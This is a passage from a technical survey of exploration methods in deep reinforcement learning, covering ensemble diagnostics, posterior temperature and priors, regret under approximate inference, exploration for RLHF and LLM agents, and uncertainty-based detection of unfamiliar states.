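| Epinet | One network plus a small addition | Several indices per update | Solves large grids (A); scales worse than HyperAgent (C) | – | Depends on a well-designed prior |
| DP-DQN | One network | About 1.8 times DQN's training (B) | 602 episodes at N = 20 (B) | – | Needs plausible artificial transitions |

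## Diagnosing an agent that explores badly or learns badly

A low score can mean that an agent failed to find rewards or that it failed to learn from the rewards it found. Bootstrapped DQN, for example, reached the first key in Montezuma's Revenge during training but never properly learned from it. Logging the best return of any training episode alongside the evaluation return can distinguish these failures. If no training episode earned the reward, the agent needs better exploration. If some episodes did but the evaluation return stayed flat, the problem is learning, and more varied exploration may make learning worse.

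### Each ensemble member does worse than a single agent

When ten ensemble members share a replay buffer, each generates only a tenth of the data it trains on. Lin and colleagues found that this can make every member perform worse than an agent trained alone, and called this the curse of diversity. They compared Bootstrapped DQN, with ten separate networks, to a single Double DQN on 55 Atari games, and an ensemble of ten soft actor-critic agents to a single one on four MuJoCo simulated-robot tasks. Each single agent had the same total amount of data as the ensemble.

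Each trained ensemble was evaluated twice, first by following one random member per episode, as in training, and then by combining all ten, with a vote on Atari and an average of their actions on the robot tasks. Individual members did worse than the single agent in most of the Atari games and in three of the four robot tasks, but combining them often made up the loss. In most games where the voting ensemble beat Double DQN, its individual members scored well below Double DQN, so most of the gain came from voting at test time. The original Atari results for Bootstrapped DQN also used a vote, which hid the weakness of individual members.

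The likely cause is that ensemble members correct their mistakes too slowly. A single agent that overrates an action soon takes it, gets a poor result and lowers its estimate. In an ensemble of ten, each member acts in only one episode in ten, and the other nine may never take the overrated action in the same state. Meanwhile, the member's network keeps changing as it trains on the others' data.

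*The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, 2021) isolated this problem by training two agents on the same batches in the same order, with only the active agent choosing actions. Across 57 Atari games, the passive agent generally failed to learn from data that were good enough for the active one. The two networks gave similar values to the active agent's preferred actions, but after 100 million steps the agents preferred different actions in more than 75% of states on average.

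Even with the active agent's training targets, the passive agent still failed in all but the easiest games, so its own poor targets worsen the problem but do not cause it. It did better relative to the active agent when the active agent took more random actions, which added more of the less-favoured actions to the data. Ostrovski and colleagues conclude that the passive agent fails mainly because its network extrapolates wrongly to actions that are rare in its data.

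Lin and colleagues adapted the experiment to match a ten-member ensemble by having the active agent act in 90% of episodes and the passive agent in 10%. Both trained on identical batches. The passive agent did much worse than the active one, by about as much as the individual ensemble members trailed Double DQN. Games with a large gap in one comparison also tended to have a large gap in the other. A low share of self-generated data is therefore enough to explain why the individual members do worse than Double DQN.

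Both agents in the experiment trained on the same data, so the comparison did not test whether covering more states and actions helps or harms. The individual ensemble members beat the passive agent, even though their data came from more policies. Lin and colleagues take this as a sign that wider coverage probably helps a great deal, but they leave a rigorous test to future work. Most Atari games do not require deep exploration, so these results show the harm from diversity more clearly than its benefit.

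Several obvious remedies did not work reliably:

- Larger replay buffers narrowed the gap in two robot tasks but left most of it in place on Atari.
- Drawing at least half of each member's training batches from its own episodes did not help.
- Switching members at every step did not help either.

Fewer members or more shared layers do help, but at the expense of the vote, as noted earlier.

Lin and colleagues' own remedy is cross-ensemble representation learning, or CERL. Each of the N members keeps its own network but gets N output heads, one for its own value function and one for each of the others':

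Q_i^j(s, a) ← r + γ Q̄_j^j(s′, a_j)

Here Q_i^j is head j on member i's network, Q̄_j^j is the frozen copy of member j's own head, and a_j is the action member j would take in s′. Member i chooses actions only with its own head, Q_i^i. The extra heads force the network's earlier layers to learn features that also predict the value of the other members' behaviour, which should help member i learn from their data.

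CERL adds at most 5% to the parameters of a ten-member Atari ensemble and barely changes the running time. On the Humanoid robot task with a buffer of 200,000 transitions, it cut the gap between a single agent and the individual members from roughly 3,000 points to about 500. When the ensemble acted by voting or by averaging its members' actions, CERL gave the best results in both sets of tasks. It hardly helped when the members already shared their convolutional layers, so it suits ensembles of separate networks.

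Too much diversity can also hurt agents that learn a policy directly. Shitanda, Omura and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Policy Diversity in Ensemble Policy Gradient in Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, studied robot simulations in which a leader policy learns from data that follower policies collect. The leader weights each follower's action by how much more or less likely the leader was to take it. If the weights w are rescaled to add up to one, the effective sample size is

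1 / Σ w²

If one of 100 samples carries half the weight and the rest share the other half equally, the effective sample size is about 4. Shitanda and colleagues raised the effective sample size by penalising followers that moved too far from the leader, and their agent learned faster than the baselines. The members of a greedy DQN ensemble have no such weights, but a builder can measure how often two members rank the same action highest.

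You can check for this symptom by evaluating a random ensemble member, the ensemble's vote and a single agent trained on the same amount of data. If the single agent beats the random member, the 90/10 experiment will show whether a low share of self-generated data could be the reason.

### A more faithful posterior does worse

A builder whose agent explores badly may try to sample from the posterior more accurately. Yet van der Vaart, Yorke-Smith and Spaan (2025), in *Priors Matter*, found that a Bayesian Q-learning agent can do better when it deliberately understates its uncertainty. Their agent runs ten chains of a Langevin-type sampler, assumes that temporal-difference errors are normally distributed, and puts a normal prior on the network's weights. A temperature T controls how concentrated the sampled distribution is:

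p(θ | data)^(1/T) ∝ [ p(data | θ) p(θ) ]^(1/T)

At T = 1 this is the ordinary posterior. If the posterior is normal, lowering the temperature to T keeps its mean and multiplies its variance by T. At T = 0 only the most probable weights remain, and the method reduces to ordinary temporal-difference training with a penalty on large weights. The cold posterior effect, first found in image classification, is the finding that performance improves at temperatures below 1.

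Van der Vaart and colleagues tried temperatures of 0, 0.01, 0.1, 0.5 and 1 on four games from MinAtar, a set of miniature Atari games, with 50 runs each. Lower temperatures did better, even on Breakout, where they had tuned the agent at T = 1. On Deep Sea, a test of exploration, an ensemble trained at T = 0 also had an advantage over the posterior after 200,000 episodes. The ten networks trained at T = 0 can still disagree because they start from different weights, so this result does not show that an agent can explore without uncertainty.

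**Wrong assumptions about errors.** The posterior can be inaccurate if it assumes normal errors and the errors are not normal. The usual argument for normality is that a Q-value sums many rewards, and sums of many independent quantities tend to be normal. But the rewards in an episode are not independent, and in sparse tasks most are zero. In a deterministic environment with perfectly learned values, every temporal-difference error would be zero.

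Van der Vaart and colleagues collected 8,192 errors from trained agents in each of 19 small environments. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, rejected both the normal and the logistic distribution in every environment. With this much data, the test can reject a normal distribution over a gap of about one percentage point, so rejection alone does not prove that assuming normal errors does much harm. The shapes of the error distributions are stronger evidence, because they differed greatly between environments even after rescaling.

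**Wrong assumptions about weights.** The weights of trained Q-networks also had heavier tails than a normal distribution. A Laplace distribution, whose density falls exponentially with distance from zero, fitted them much better. If both priors have the same standard deviation, a weight more than four standard deviations from zero is about 55 times as probable under a Laplace prior as under a normal one.

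Replacing the normal prior with a Laplace prior takes about one line of code and improved returns at T = 1 without further tuning. Van der Vaart and colleagues also learned a prior for each layer from networks trained on environments outside MinAtar. The learned priors improved returns more than the Laplace prior did, and nearly closed the gap between T = 1 and T = 0 in three of the four games. Changing the prior had little effect at T = 0.

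Learning the error distribution was less successful. Even with distributions fitted to a trained agent's errors in the same game, the agents did much worse than those with only a learned prior, and on Asterix they learned nothing. The fitted distributions had sharp peaks, which probably made training by gradient descent hard. The agent at T = 1 beat the one at T = 0 in the other three games, but only because both had become worse, so closing the gap between temperatures is not enough as a goal.

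Lowering the temperature also changes the assumptions. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Zhang, 2024) shows that a posterior at another temperature is an ordinary posterior with a different prior and likelihood. If both are normal, T = 0.1 gives the same posterior as T = 1 with their standard deviations divided by about 3.2. For the MinAtar agent, that would mean reducing the standard deviation of the assumed error from 0.56 to 0.18 and that of the prior from 1.68 to 0.53. Both values lie within the ranges that van der Vaart and colleagues searched, so part of the effect on Breakout may arise because 90 tuning trials missed a better setting.

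Zhang also shows that wrong assumptions produce the cold posterior effect only when the posterior underfits, meaning it fits the training data less closely than it could. This suggests running the agent at T = 1, 0.1 and 0 with everything else fixed. If the colder versions collect more reward and have lower training errors, the builder should reduce the assumed noise or try a Laplace prior before working on a better sampler.

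A better sampler may not help much. In *Bayesian Model-Free Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Van der Vaart (2026) trained ensembles with sequential Monte Carlo, which is designed to produce posterior samples. These ensembles explored in a directed way, but in some environments they were no more efficient than standard ensembles.

### Regret keeps growing at a steady rate

When an agent learns successfully, its regret per episode falls towards zero. If cumulative regret still grows linearly late in training, the agent is repeating some mistake at a constant rate, and the posterior approximation may be the cause.

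The regret proofs for PSRL, including Goo and Hong's, rely on sampling from the exact posterior, which makes the sampled and true optimal values equal on average. With an approximate posterior, the two averages may differ, and the difference can add to the regret in every episode.

Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke (2019), in *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference*, prove that even a very small error can cause regret proportional to the number of steps if it never shrinks. They measure the error with a family of divergences that includes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

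KL(q, p) = Σ q log(q / p)

Suppose a bandit has two options. Option B always pays 5. Option A pays a fixed amount, either 4 or 6, and the agent assigns probability 0.1 to 6. If A actually pays 6, an exact Thompson sampling agent chooses A with probability 0.1 on each step until it has tried it once, which reveals what A pays. Before that first try, the agent earns on average a total of 9 less than it would have by always choosing A.

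Suppose the approximation q drops the less likely hypothesis and always samples "A pays 4". Its divergence from the posterior p is log(1/0.9), or about 0.105. The agent always chooses B, which reveals nothing about A, so the posterior and the error never change, and the agent loses 1 on every step. A small ensemble can fail in the same way if none of its members represents the correct hypothesis.

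Forced exploration fixes this kind of error. At step t, the agent picks a random option with probability 1/t and otherwise samples as before. This probability shrinks to zero, but slowly enough that the agent keeps trying every option. Once the agent has tried A, the posterior rules out the hypothesis that A's reward is 4. An approximation that kept sampling this hypothesis would have infinite divergence, so an agent whose approximation has bounded error must switch to A.

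The opposite error is to keep sampling a hypothesis that the data have ruled out. Suppose the agent has learned that A's reward is 6, but its approximation still samples the hypothesis that A's reward is 4 on 5% of steps. The divergence with the two distributions in the other order, KL(p, q), is log(1/0.95), or about 0.051. Forced exploration can't help because the agent already has the data it needs.

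| Agent, when A really pays 6 | Average loss over 1,000 steps | Over 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Exact Thompson sampling | 9 | 9 |
| Never samples "A pays 6" | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Same, with forced exploration | About 37 | About 1,130 |
| Has learned the answer but picks B on 5% of steps | 50 | 50,000 |

Phan and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations of a two-armed bandit with noisy rewards. They compared exact sampling with approximations whose standard deviation was 0.3 or 4.5 times the posterior's. Both approximations had higher regret than exact sampling. Forced exploration helped the narrow approximation but not the wide one. It also helped small ensembles, and variational inference on a 50-armed bandit.

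They diagnosed the cause by exchanging data. When the narrow approximation chose actions from a posterior trained on an exact sampler's data, its regret fell sharply, so its own data had been the problem. The wide approximation's regret hardly changed. A builder can run the same test on any problem small enough for exact sampling.

These theorems describe the worst case. Phan and colleagues stress that low regret is still possible with a constant error, but that a small divergence alone does not guarantee it. Later results guarantee low regret by adding a second condition. *Generalized Bayesian Upper Confidence Bound with Approximate Inference for Bandit Problems* (Huang, Lam and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for bandits with success-or-failure rewards, regret per step goes to zero if the KL divergence is bounded in both directions. Its agent acts on a high quantile of the approximate posterior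 instead of a sample. *Bayesian Bandit Algorithms with Approximate Inference in Stochastic Linear Bandits* (Huang, Lam and Zhang, 2024) shows that, for linear bandits, Thompson sampling keeps its usual regret rate, with larger constants, if two different divergences are bounded.

Both directions of the KL divergence matter because each detects a different error. In the small bandit, dropping the hypothesis "A pays 6" makes KL(p, q) infinite, and continuing to sample a hypothesis that the data have ruled out makes KL(q, p) infinite. Variational methods usually minimise only KL(q, p), so they can drop hypotheses without making the objective infinite.

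Nobody can compute either divergence for a deep Q-network, so a builder has to judge from the agent's behaviour. A useful check late in training is to compare the return from following sampled value functions with the return from acting greedily on their average. If acting on the average does clearly better and the gap doesn't shrink, the agent is probably exploring too much. If both settle at the same return, below what another method has reached, it is probably exploring too little.

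Forced exploration fixes less of the problem in long tasks than in bandits, because random single actions are only dithering. Making the agent follow a freshly initialised ensemble member for whole episodes would be closer to what forced exploration does in bandits, but the bandit proof does not cover it.

Exact posterior sampling can still fail if the model is wrong. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) describes Thompson sampling's behaviour in this case as poorly understood. In deep agents, regret can also stay high because the network has lost plasticity, or because changes in the prior between successive states act like false rewards.

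### Exploration changes when the rewards are rescaled

In Bayesian regression with known noise, the width of the posterior depends on the number of observations, the assumed noise and the prior, but not on the size of the rewards. Suppose two actions have estimated values of 1.0 and 0.8, each with a posterior standard deviation of 0.1. Thompson sampling picks the worse-looking action about 8% of the time. Dividing all rewards by ten without changing the other settings raises this to 44%, while multiplying them by ten lowers it to practically zero.

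Direct evidence for deep agents is limited. Van der Vaart and colleagues used an assumed error of 0.56 on MinAtar but had to search for a new value on Deep Sea, where 0.1 worked well. They note that builders usually have to guess or tune this number in advance. Many Atari agents, including those of Lin and colleagues, clip each reward to the range −1 to 1. Clipping reduces the differences in scale between games, but a reward of 100 then counts the same as a reward of 1.

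One check is to multiply the rewards, the assumed noise and the prior scale by the same factor, which should leave the agent's behavior much the same. If the behavior changes substantially, a fixed setting elsewhere, such as a clipping threshold or the size of the initial weights, is also controlling exploration.

### Results differ from one random seed to the next

Exploration results are often all-or-nothing, because a run that never finds the reward scores nothing. Five successes in five runs are weak evidence that an agent explores reliably, since an agent that fails 45% of the time would still produce them about once in 20 attempts. For 30 successes in 30 runs, the failure rate that would give the same odds is below 10%.

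Lin and colleagues used five seeds per Atari game and 30 per robot task. Their overall Atari conclusion combines 55 games, so it is more reliable than a five-seed result on a single game, but their tests of remedies covered only four games and are less certain. For Deep Sea, van der Vaart and colleagues used 40 seeds, which gives a success rate near 50% a standard error of about 8 percentage points, compared with 22 for five seeds. The share of runs that succeed is worth reporting alongside the average return, since an average of 0.5 can mean that half the runs failed completely.

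### A checklist in order

The cheapest checks come first, and each one makes the later ones easier to interpret.

1. **Look for the reward in the training data.** If it never appears, go to step 2. If it appears but the evaluation return stays flat, go to step 5.
2. **Run Deep Sea on increasingly large grids, with at least 20 seeds.** If the agent fails at N = 20, check that it keeps one sample for the whole episode and gives each member its own training target.
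3. **Measure disagreement between members in familiar and unfamiliar states.** If they agree everywhere, increase the prior scale. Agreement is not proof of knowledge, especially in large networks, where disagreement can collapse. If they still disagree in states they have visited many times, reduce the prior scale or train for longer.
4. **Rescale the rewards, noise and prior together.** If behaviour changes, find the setting responsible before tuning anything else.
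5. **Compare a random member, the combined ensemble and a single agent.** If the random member is worst, run the 90/10 experiment. If its passive agent also falls behind, try CERL with separate networks, or use fewer members and accept a weaker vote.
6. **Plot cumulative regret.** If it climbs in a straight line, compare sampled value functions with their average to see whether the agent explores too much or too little. Add forced exploration only if it explores too little.
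7. **Lower the temperature, if the agent has one.** If returns improve, revise the assumed noise and the prior before replacing the sampler.
8. **Repeat the final comparison with new seeds.** Use seeds that played no part in tuning, and give the baseline the same tuning effort.

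## Applying the method to language models

The agents described so far receive a reward from their environment. A language model that answers questions often gets no reward until a person judges its answer. These judgements are slow and expensive to collect, so choosing which answers to have judged is an exploration problem.

### Training from human comparisons

Developers usually collect judgements as comparisons: a person sees a prompt and two answers and picks the better one. A separate network, the reward model, learns from these choices to give each answer a score R such that

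P(answer 1 preferred) = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

For example, if two answers score 2 and 1, people should prefer the higher-scoring one 73% of the time. Developers then train the language model to write answers that score well, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

The prompt is the state and the complete answer is the action, so each episode has one step and the task is a bandit problem with an enormous number of actions. Standard systems explore passively, by showing people two answers sampled from the language model. Li, Oh and Li (2025) point out in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* that passive exploration may never find the best answer if the model gives it a very low probability. Systems can use a posterior over reward functions to choose more informative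 pairs.

### Thompson sampling for pairs of answers

Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, compared four ways of choosing the pair. Passive exploration took two answers straight from Gemini Nano, a small language model. The other methods chose from 100 candidate answers by the same model:

- **Boltzmann exploration** uses a single reward model and picks answers at random, favouring high scores.
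- **Infomax** uses an ensemble of ten reward models and picks the pair whose predicted winner varies most across the ensemble.
- **Double Thompson sampling** draws one ensemble member and takes its favourite answer, then keeps drawing members until one has a different favourite.

Double Thompson sampling did best. It needed about a tenth as many comparisons to match what passive exploration achieved with 30,000. Boltzmann exploration was the best method without uncertainty estimates, but it did much worse than double Thompson sampling. Infomax did very well early on and then fell far behind.

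This is probably because infomax favors informative comparisons whether or not they help find the best answer. Suppose answers A and B each have an average score of 3 across the ensemble, with a standard deviation of 0.5, while C and D each average −3, with a standard deviation of 1. The ensemble's predictions vary most on whether C beats D, so infomax selects that pair for comparison. Double Thompson sampling selects A and B instead, because both are almost certainly better than C and D.

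Dwaracherla and colleagues did not change the language model in these experiments. To test a reward model, they had it pick the best of 100 new answers. They also replaced the human raters with a simulator, a reward model built on the much larger Gemini Pro.

### Efficient Exploration at Scale

In 2026, several of the same researchers trained the language model too. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* starts from a Gemma model with nine billion parameters and uses 200,000 training prompts on subjects such as writing, coding and mathematics. Each round of training covers 64 prompts:

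1. The current language model writes 16 answers to each prompt.
2. The algorithm selects two of the 16, and a simulated rater chooses between them.
3. The reward model trains on the 64 choices.
4. The language model trains on pairs of answers scored by the updated reward model, including the highest- and lowest-scoring of the 16. It then does the same with 64 further prompts that need no rater.

The reward model has one main output branch for its best estimate and an ensemble of 100 small trainable branches, each with a fixed prior. Adding the outputs of one branch and its prior to the main estimate gives one plausible reward function. The ensemble increases the number of parameters by well under 5%, and training it leaves the shared layers unchanged.

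The algorithm selects the pair of answers for which the predicted probability of winning varies most across the 100 reward functions. Suppose an answer's predicted chance of winning is 10% under half of them and 90% under the other half. The variance is 0.16, and a label would help to show which half is right. If the predicted chance is 50% under all 100, the variance is zero. The rater's choice is just as hard to predict as in the first case, but the uncertainty is aleatoric, so a label would teach the model little. In one example, the task is to classify a comment about drinking water as positive or negative. The least informative pair is "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative is "positive" and "Neutral."

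The algorithm uses the infomax rule rather than posterior sampling, because it never draws one reward function and acts on it. Infomax may suit this setting better than the earlier setting because the language model improves during training, so fewer of its candidate answers are already known to be bad. The 2026 experiments do not include double Thompson sampling, so they do not show which rule is better here.

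The language model was trained continuously, and earlier online methods of this kind had improved for a while and then collapsed. If the reward model estimates an 80% chance that one answer beats another, the update raises the likely winner's probability with a weight of 0.3 and lowers the other's with the same weight. The researchers prevented the collapse without lowering the learning rate by adding a small positive number, which they call an "affirmative nudge", to every weight.

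### How much of the gain comes from uncertainty

The experiments compared four versions of the training procedure:

| Version | When the models train | Which answers the rater compares |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | After all the choices are in | Two samples from the original model |
| Periodic | From scratch after every 25,600 choices | Two samples from the latest model |
| Online | After every 64 choices | Two of 16 at random |
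| Information-directed | After every 64 choices | The pair with the most varied predictions |

The information-directed version needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match the offline version with 200,000. Part of this tenfold gain came from training online, which did much better than offline training even with randomly chosen pairs. Choosing pairs by uncertainty added a further large gain. Comparing the last two rows nearly isolates the value of using uncertainty, because the only other difference in the main reward estimate is a larger output branch, which did not help the other versions.

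A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback simulated all the human choices and also judged the final answers. The results therefore show how quickly the algorithm learns the reward model's preferences, and they would not reveal answers that the reward model scores highly but people would not.

The paper's most striking figure, a 1,000-fold gain, is an extrapolation. The researchers fitted the curve

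win rate = 1 − 0.5(n/a)^(−b)

to the results, where n is the number of choices and a and b are constants for each algorithm. The fitted curves predict that a million choices with the information-directed version would match a billion with the offline version. That extends the offline curve to 5,000 times the largest number of choices in the experiments. If the curve is right at 200,000 choices but its exponent b is 10% too high, the offline version would need 2.3 times as many choices as predicted.

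### When informative pairs are poor training data

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) found in *ActiveUltraFeedback* that double Thompson sampling can do worse than choosing pairs of answers at random. They collected answers from 30 open-weight language models, selected one pair per prompt, and had another language model judge it. They trained an eight-billion-parameter model on the labelled pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which doesn't use a separate reward model. They also trained a new reward model on the same pairs. The table gives the improvement over the starting model.

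| How the pair is chosen | Language model, average of four benchmarks | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Infomax | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling | +0.127 | +0.312 |

Double Thompson sampling found good answers, but it often paired two strong ones, and DPO learns little from comparing answers of similar quality. Melikidze and colleagues introduced a reversed version, which takes the best answer under one draw from the posterior and the worst under another. It keeps the randomness of posterior sampling but produces pairs with a clear difference in quality.

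These results are compatible with the earlier ones. Dwaracherla and colleagues used their reward model only to find the best of 100 answers, so its accuracy on the strongest candidates was most important. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* uses uncertain pairs for rater queries but also trains the language model on pairs with a large gap in score. DPO uses the same pair for both purposes. The ranking also depends on the training algorithm, since random pairs and double Thompson sampling did much better with two alternatives to DPO, though only on large datasets. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), which tests a different uncertainty rule with DPO, is another reason to include random selection as a baseline.

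### POETS: sampling a policy

An ensemble of full language models would require far too much computation, and Li and colleagues consider uncertainty estimates generally impractical at this scale. They instead add a bonus for answers that the original model rarely gives, although an answer's rarity only roughly indicates how little is known about it, as with visit counts in other tasks. They also prove that some earlier bonuses, when combined with the usual penalty for moving away from the original model, led to the same policies as no bonus at all.

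Menet, Krause and Rahimi (2026), in *POETS*, show that an ensemble of policies can be cheap. Their method approximates a form of Thompson sampling that stays close to the original model. The exact version draws a reward function r from the posterior and then chooses answer a with probability

π(a) ∝ π_ref(a) exp(r(a)/β)

Here π_ref is the original model, and β controls how closely the policy stays to it. Suppose the original model gives answers A and B probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and B's sampled reward is 1 higher than A's. The policy then picks B 45% of the time at β = 0.5 and more than 99.9% of the time at β = 0.1. As β approaches zero, the rule becomes ordinary Thompson sampling.

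The equation can also be solved for the reward. If a policy has raised B's probability from 10% to 45% at β = 0.5, the implied reward for B is higher by 1. Each policy in an ensemble therefore represents a reward function, so drawing a policy at random also draws a reward function, without the need for a separate reward model.

POETS uses 16 policies that share nearly all their weights and differ only in small trainable additions to the output layer. As in Bootstrapped DQN, each policy gives every training example a random weight, here drawn from a Poisson distribution with mean 1. For each answer, POETS picks one policy at random and uses it from beginning to end. On an eight-billion-parameter model, the ensemble increased running time by 7.7% and peak memory by 16.8%, and eight policies did about as well as 16.

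The additions start with an output of zero, so all 16 policies are identical at first. The ensemble has no prior disagreement about untried answers, and early exploration depends on the language model's randomness. The identical start may explain why resampling clearly increased diversity here but made no difference to Bootstrapped DQN on Atari, where the members started from different random functions.

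With a single policy, POETS reduces to GRPO, a standard method that compares the reward of each answer with the average for a group of answers to the same prompt. Menet and colleagues compared the two on several kinds of task:

- **Design tasks.** POETS found good proteins, molecules and quantum circuits with fewer trials than GRPO. On quantum circuits, it needed to reuse past data to match a rival whose reward model had features designed for the task.
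- **Competition mathematics.** POETS learned faster on problems from the AIME competition, and reusing old answers did not cause it to overfit as GRPO did.
- **Programming.** Both methods trained on the few public tests for 175 problems. GRPO overfitted to those tests, while the gains from POETS carried over to the hidden ones. GRPO had the same fast-learning addition to its output layer, so this result isolates the ensemble better than a comparison with ordinary GRPO would.

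Menet and colleagues prove a regret bound for the exact version of their sampling rule. The bound grows with √(Tγ), where T is the number of steps and γ is the most the agent could learn about the reward in those steps. It doesn't cover the ensemble, whose approximation error nobody has quantified.

### Carrying out PSRL in words

A language model can also carry out posterior sampling without any training. Arumugam and Griffiths (2025), in *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents*, assign the steps of PSRL, which samples a model of the environment for each episode, to three language models:

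1. The sampler reads a written summary of what the agent knows and how uncertain it is, then writes down one hypothesis that fits.
2. The policy model acts for the whole episode as if that hypothesis were true.
3. The updater reads the record of the episode and rewrites the summary.

The written summary takes the place of the posterior. No prompt tells the models to explore, since exploration comes from the sampling step.

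One test was a combination lock with three different digits, which gives 720 possible codes. After entering each digit, the agent learns whether that digit is in the right place, in the wrong place or absent. Suppose it tries 1-2-3 and learns that 1 is absent, 2 is in the wrong place and 3 is right. The code must then start with 2 and end with 3, which leaves seven candidates for the middle digit. The sampler picks one of the seven codes, the policy model enters it, and the updater rules it out if it fails. If the models make no mistakes, the agent needs four more attempts on average.

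Arumugam and Griffiths compared their agent with three others built from language models. Reflexion has a model write advice after each episode. In-context reinforcement learning (ICRL) shows the model its past episodes, or a random selection of them. In-context policy iteration (ICPI) has models predict the results of each action, then chooses the best action.

| Task | What the agent has to find | Result for PSRL in words |
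|---|---|---|
| Bandit with five options | The option that pays off 60% of the time, not 40% | Lower regret than ordinary Thompson sampling over 100 steps, at the best setting |
| Customer service | A solution to a customer's problem within 20 turns | Far ahead of the other agents if the prior included the true solution |
| RiverSwim, three states | A large reward upstream, against the current | Similar to ordinary PSRL with o1-mini, poor with GPT-4o |
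| Combination lock | The code, within eight attempts | Lower regret than all three other agents |
| Wordle | A five-letter word, within six attempts | Lower regret than all three other agents |

In Wordle, the best competing method did not significantly outperform PSRL with GPT-4o, even when it used the stronger DeepSeek-R1 model. PSRL therefore contributed something that a stronger model alone did not. The samples were small, though, with 20 to 40 runs per task.

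The agent's failures can be traced to its sampler and its prior. In the bandit, the sampler's hypotheses usually favoured the option with the most successes so far, which made the agent nearly greedy. Arumugam and Griffiths had to raise the sampler's temperature, which controls the randomness of its text, to 1.2 before the agent explored much as Thompson sampling does. In the customer service task, GPT-4o wrote the prior as a list of possible causes, which sometimes left out the true one. The agent then did no better than the other agents, and it improved only when the researchers made sure the list included the true cause.

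The method's most serious weakness appeared in RiverSwim, where swimming upstream succeeds only 35% of the time, so the agent has to keep track of probabilities and plan several steps ahead. With o1-mini, the agent could handle a river of three states, but with four its regret grew linearly. The sampler kept giving some probability to transitions that do not exist. The policy model often made poor choices that led to a small reward downstream, even when the sampled hypothesis was accurate. In earlier runs with GPT-4o, the updater also occasionally left a transition out of the summary, which ended learning if the route upstream depended on it. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may handle longer rivers.

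The agent also inherits a limitation of Thompson sampling: it only enters codes that could be correct. With seven candidates left for the middle digit of the lock, it therefore tests one new digit per attempt. An agent that could also enter codes it has already ruled out could test three. Arumugam and Griffiths used language models to implement a version of information-directed sampling, which opened the lock in fewer attempts.

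### Long tasks with delayed reward

Researchers have hardly tested these methods on tasks that require deep exploration. Training from comparisons provides immediate feedback on each answer. The lock and Wordle give feedback on every digit or letter, which Arumugam and Griffiths chose so that the agent would not have to work out which of its actions had mattered. RiverSwim is the only one of these tasks where the agent must pass through unrewarded states, and the agent could not handle four states.

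In a conversation, a clarifying question may be the best reply because of what the user says next, but a reward model that scores each reply separately can't account for that. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* suggests adding a value model that predicts later rewards. The value model's uncertainty would then have to pass back from later turns to earlier ones, which in value-based agents requires separate training targets for each ensemble member. Dwaracherla and colleagues likewise left deep exploration in dialogue to future work.

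In POETS, the reward implied by a policy includes an unknown constant, which cancels when all the answers being compared respond to the same prompt. The method is harder to apply to tasks with rewards at several steps, because the constant then depends on the state and cancels less easily.

Researchers are already training language models on longer tasks by other means. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) penalises actions that produce no new information in simulated household and shopping tasks. The penalty discourages an agent from repeating itself, but the method has no posterior and gives the agent no sampled hypothesis to follow. A text version of Deep Sea would test more directly whether the methods in this section can explore deeply.

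## Testing whether the agent knows what it does not know

People could also use disagreement between ensemble members as a warning that an agent is about to act on something it hasn't learned. In their 2016 paper on Bootstrapped DQN, Osband and colleagues wrote that their agent, unlike DQN, "can know what it doesn't know". Their evidence was a video of ten ensemble members voting on each move in several Atari games. The members all agreed at clearly crucial moments and disagreed at less important ones.

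The members' votes are a poor measure of the agent's knowledge. If two actions are both worth 5, tiny differences between members split the vote even when every member's estimates are almost exactly right. Conversely, three members that value "left" at 2, 5 and 8 and "right" at 1, 4 and 7 all vote for left, although they disagree widely about what it is worth. The pattern in the video could therefore come from members that have accurate estimates for the games and split only where the choice makes little difference.

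Better evidence would show that disagreement is larger where the estimates are further from the truth, that it is larger in unfamiliar states, and that it falls only where the agent has gathered relevant data. A researcher can easily test the last condition in a simulator by collecting many extra transitions in one region, continuing training, and checking whether disagreement also falls in regions the agent has never visited. Dropout does badly on this test because its spread either ignores the amount of data or shrinks everywhere at once. In *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues (2019) compared dropout with bootstrapped value networks throughout training and found that the bootstrapped networks tended to give more reliable uncertainty estimates.

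### Correlation, AUC and calibration

To measure correlation with error, the builder records the disagreement and the size of the error in many states and calculates the correlation between them. The true value is usually unknown, so builders commonly substitute the return the agent goes on to earn. But *RE-SAC* (2026), a study of bus fleet control, points out that a single return is not the expected value. If an action leads to a return of 0 or 10 with equal probability, an agent that correctly values it at 5 appears to be wrong by 5 on every trial. The builder should average many returns from the same state, which requires a simulator that can restart there.

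Disagreement also misses any error that the members share. If member k estimates Q_k, the members' average is Q̄ and the true value is q, then

average of (Q_k − q)² = (Q̄ − q)² + variance of the Q_k

If three ensemble members predict 4, 5 and 6, the variance of their predictions is 0.67. If the true value is 9, the error they share adds 16 to their mean squared error, but it cannot be detected from their predictions.

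The area under the ROC curve (AUC) measures how well disagreement separates unfamiliar states from familiar ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar state has higher disagreement than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5, perfect separation gives 1, and a score below 0.5 means familiar states tend to have higher disagreement. *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (2021) notes that the AUC does not depend on the alarm threshold. This makes detectors easy to compare, but it doesn't show how many alarms would be false. A detector with an AUC above 0.9 might flag 90% of unfamiliar states and 5% of familiar ones. If one state in a thousand is unfamiliar, fewer than 2% of that detector's alarms are correct.

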